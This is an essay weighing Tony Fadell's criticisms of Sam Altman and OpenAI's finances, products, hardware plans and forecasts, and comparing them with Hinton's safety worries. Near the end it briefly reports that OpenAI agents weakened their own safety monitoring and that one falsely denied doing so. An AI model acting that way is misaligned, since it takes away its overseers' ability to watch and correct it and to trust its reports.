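His most serious accusation is that Altman is trying to make OpenAI "too big to fail", a phrase people usually apply to banks whose collapse would do so much damage that governments rescue them. OpenAI was then reportedly seeking $50 billion. Fadell says it wants money from as many investors and governments as possible, so that they can't let it go under. He called this "a really dangerous game", and was especially worried about circular deals, in which a supplier invests in OpenAI and OpenAI spends the money on that supplier's products.

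Fadell offered this as his belief about Altman's plans and gave no inside evidence. The best support for it came from the podcast's host, who mentioned that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had talked about a "backstop", meaning government help if things went wrong. Fadell acknowledged that the company had backed away from the idea but assumed people there still discussed it.

OpenAI is clearly losing money. It planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 against revenue of roughly $25 billion, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* (2026). These figures fit Fadell's claim that OpenAI is "bleeding money", but they don't establish his claim that it loses more on each user as it grows, because part of the computing is used to develop new models, and that cost doesn't rise with every new subscriber.

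Fadell's own career is also a reason to be patient with OpenAI's losses. He told Lenny's Podcast that Apple made no money on the first iPods or the first iPhones. His rule is that a new product needs three generations, one to make it, one to fix it and one to fix the business. More is at stake with OpenAI, though. A failed iPod could have ruined Apple, which he says was close to bankruptcy at the time, but it wouldn't have threatened the chip industry.

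He expects Google to win instead, because it has its own chips, data centres, applications and data, plus an advertising business to pay for them. The forecast was generous, given that he had mocked Google's staff on stage in 2024, but it wasn't unusual. A month earlier, Shontell (2025) had reported in *OpenAI vs. Apple?* that investors thought Google could win the LLM race by a wide margin. The podcast's host objected that a general assistant is itself a product, and that ChatGPT gets more useful as it learns about its user. Fadell replied that Google and Apple already know far more about their users than OpenAI does.

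Fadell also uses that gap to explain the device OpenAI is developing with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer. In November 2026 he told Edwards that OpenAI needs information about a user's surroundings and that Apple's privacy rules keep it from getting enough of this through the iPhone. An iPhone app has to ask permission to use features such as location and the microphone. A separate device with its own sensors could connect to the phone once, like a pair of headphones, and send everything it picks up back to OpenAI. Fadell pictures the device as "a stripped-out smartphone without a screen".

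Altman has given a different reason. According to Fortune (2025), he wants a device that brings its users peace and calm. Both explanations could be true. Fadell's is a guess, though an informed one, because he worked with Ive for about a decade. In January he thought the device was probably something like a pen, and by November he was listing a phone, a pendant, a pen and a speaker.

Fadell wants AI to have much of the same information. In June he said a modern Nest would have used sensors around the home to track when people came and went and work out who was in a room, though he thought this needn't invade their privacy. So his objection must be to avoiding Apple's permission system, and OpenAI could answer it by asking users for permission itself.

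The remark was most likely a jab at hype, because overclaiming was the only complaint in Fadell's later case against OpenAI that was fully formed in 2024. He had also urged businesses to concentrate on what works today, which is part of his complaint about products. The financial worry existed in outline, since Recall lists a prediction that people would come to see the LLM boom as partly a bubble. Privacy doesn't come up in the accounts of the interview, and the transparency he demanded was about training data and errors. OpenAI didn't buy Ive's start-up until May 2025.

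### Hinton's criticism of Altman

Three weeks before Fadell's interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had also insulted Altman. At a press briefing about his Nobel Prize, Hinton said he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Altman. The student was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton*). Sutskever had joined three other board members in removing Altman in November 2023 but soon regretted it.

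Unlike Fadell, Hinton gave a reason. When someone at the briefing asked about the comment, he said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits".

Hinton and Fadell had nearly opposite worries. Hinton fears that AI will become more intelligent than people and that nobody will be able to control it, while Fadell complained that AI did less than its promoters claimed. Hinton also said that quite a few good researchers expected AI to overtake human intelligence within 20 years. Their forecast is looser than Altman's, but they also see this as a real prospect. If Hinton is right, Altman's talk of superintelligence is not empty, and the question is whether Altman is careful enough about it.

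Fadell moved slightly closer to Hinton in 2026. On the Newcomer Podcast he complained of people with "questionable value systems" running AI companies, and in June he criticised large companies for offering sex chatbots. He contrasted them with Steve Jobs, who he said had rejected a suggestion to sell pornography through iTunes. But these are moral objections to what companies sell, and they still don't include Hinton's fear of losing control of AI.

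### Altman's claims and how they turned out

Altman had given his critics material in "The Intelligence Age", an essay he published on 23 September 2024, five weeks before Fadell's interview. In it, he suggested that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, could arrive in "a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*. The longer quotation in Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* shows that he was more cautious about the date. He called this timing possible and added that "it may take longer", but was "confident we'll get there".

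Counting from the essay, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032, so nobody could have disproved the forecast in October 2024, and nobody can yet. There was still good reason to be suspicious of it, because a forecast like this helps a company that is raising money, and OpenAI announced its funding round nine days after the essay.

Fadell was also not the first to complain. Six weeks before his interview, an essay in Fortune (2024) criticised Altman's habit of promising astonishing leaps in capability and accused the industry of passing off error-prone systems as nearly AGI. Altman didn't become more modest straight away. In November 2024, according to notes by Glenn Lockwood, he said "we basically know what to go do" to achieve AGI, but in 2025 he called AGI, his company's stated aim, "not a super-useful term".

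Fadell's medical example was about hallucination, a subject on which Altman's record is easier to check. In June 2023, at a university in Delhi, Ganesh Bagler, a professor who uses AI to invent recipes, asked Altman what he planned to do about made-up answers. Altman replied that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people wouldn't still be talking about it by then (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt*).

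Altman's deadline fell between December 2024 and June 2025, so it hadn't passed when Fadell spoke. The second half of the forecast was wrong, since people still talk about hallucination constantly, including OpenAI's own researchers. The first half is harder to judge because Altman didn't put a number on "much better". OpenAI's models have improved, but GPT-6.2 Astra still often bluffs when it doesn't know an answer.

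At the same event, Altman told the audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". They laughed, but the comment makes Fadell's insult look misdirected, since Altman had publicly admitted the flaw 16 months before Fadell warned of it. A fairer accusation would be that Altman knew ChatGPT was unreliable and went on selling it for all sorts of purposes.

O'Brien's article also reported disagreement among experts about whether anyone could fix the problem. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said "This isn't fixable", because a language model only produces likely text and is right by chance. She expected better models to keep making errors that would be harder to notice. Fadell's position is between hers and Altman's. He told the Newcomer Podcast that LLMs have "fundamental problems", but he thinks narrower training and guard rails can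 make them dependable.

Events since then have supported Altman more on capability than on reliability. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). A system that only sounded knowledgeable couldn't have done this. According to Recall's summary, Fadell also doubted in 2024 that the current approach to AI would improve significantly. If that paraphrase is accurate, he was badly wrong.

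However, a computer program checked the main proof about the Poincaré conjecture and would have caught a made-up step. No program can check whether a patient really mentioned a symptom to a doctor if the only record is a faulty transcript. An AI system can therefore be brilliant at mathematics and still be risky in the situation Fadell described.

OpenAI's agents have also caused problems that few people would have predicted. The company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) then reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one falsely denied doing so. These cases support Fadell's warning that "we don't know what problems it causes". But OpenAI disclosed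 them itself, which is close to what he had asked AI companies to do.

Altman has conceded the kind of mistake Fadell would expect. In a podcast that Windows Central covered in August 2026, he said he had expected the software business to be disrupted much faster after GPT-4 came out in 2023. "I was wrong about a few things", he said, blaming the economy's inertia. Windows Central thought he was effectively blaming people for not adopting his products. Fadell would probably say that OpenAI hadn't given them a good enough reason to.

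### Fadell's investments and expertise

Fadell has invested in the kind of AI he recommends, and Nabla is only one example. During the 2024 interview he also praised Orionis, which uses AI to develop drugs, and Plumerai, which makes very small models for tasks such as recognising people in video. According to Recall's list of topics, he discussed both companies within a few minutes of his attack on LLMs. He seems to have joined the board of Orionis since then, as he first mentioned being on it in the 2026 interviews. StartupIntros lists him as a lead investor in a $25 million round in 2022 for Smartex.ai, which uses cameras and AI to find faults in textiles.

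On Lenny's Podcast he added Simbe Robotics, whose robots count stock in shops, and Greyparrot, which sorts recycling. He contrasted these businesses with "pipe dream AGI". He also said he avoids companies with enormous valuations because investing that late can't produce a good return. So he has a commercial reason to tell people that specialised AI is better value than OpenAI.

But he also stands to gain from the boom he criticises, because AI chip companies benefit when the industry builds larger models. He told the same podcast that he had invested early in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, and in a company the transcript calls "Grok", probably the chip maker Groq, which YesPress lists among his investments. He had also joined the board of the chip designer Arm in 2022 (Arm, 2022). A possible job at Apple is another interest. In January 2026 people were mentioning him as a successor to its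 chief executive, Tim Cook, although AppleInsider joked that the only person doing so might be Fadell. He said he would take the call.

None of this makes his arguments wrong. He may well have invested in specialised AI because he already believed in it, as his work on the Nest thermostat suggests. But he was also selling something, and an audience that heard him mock Altman's salesmanship should have known that.

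Fadell has spent decades finding out what customers will pay for, including at General Magic, where he helped build clever devices that almost nobody needed. That makes him worth hearing on whether ChatGPT is a good product or OpenAI a sound business. His experience is much less help in predicting what LLMs will be able to do, which has surprised many people who study them full-time. Altman isn't a neutral judge of that either, but he runs OpenAI and can see results from its models before the public does. He was probably better informed than Fadell about the future of the technology, which was the subject of Fadell's jab.
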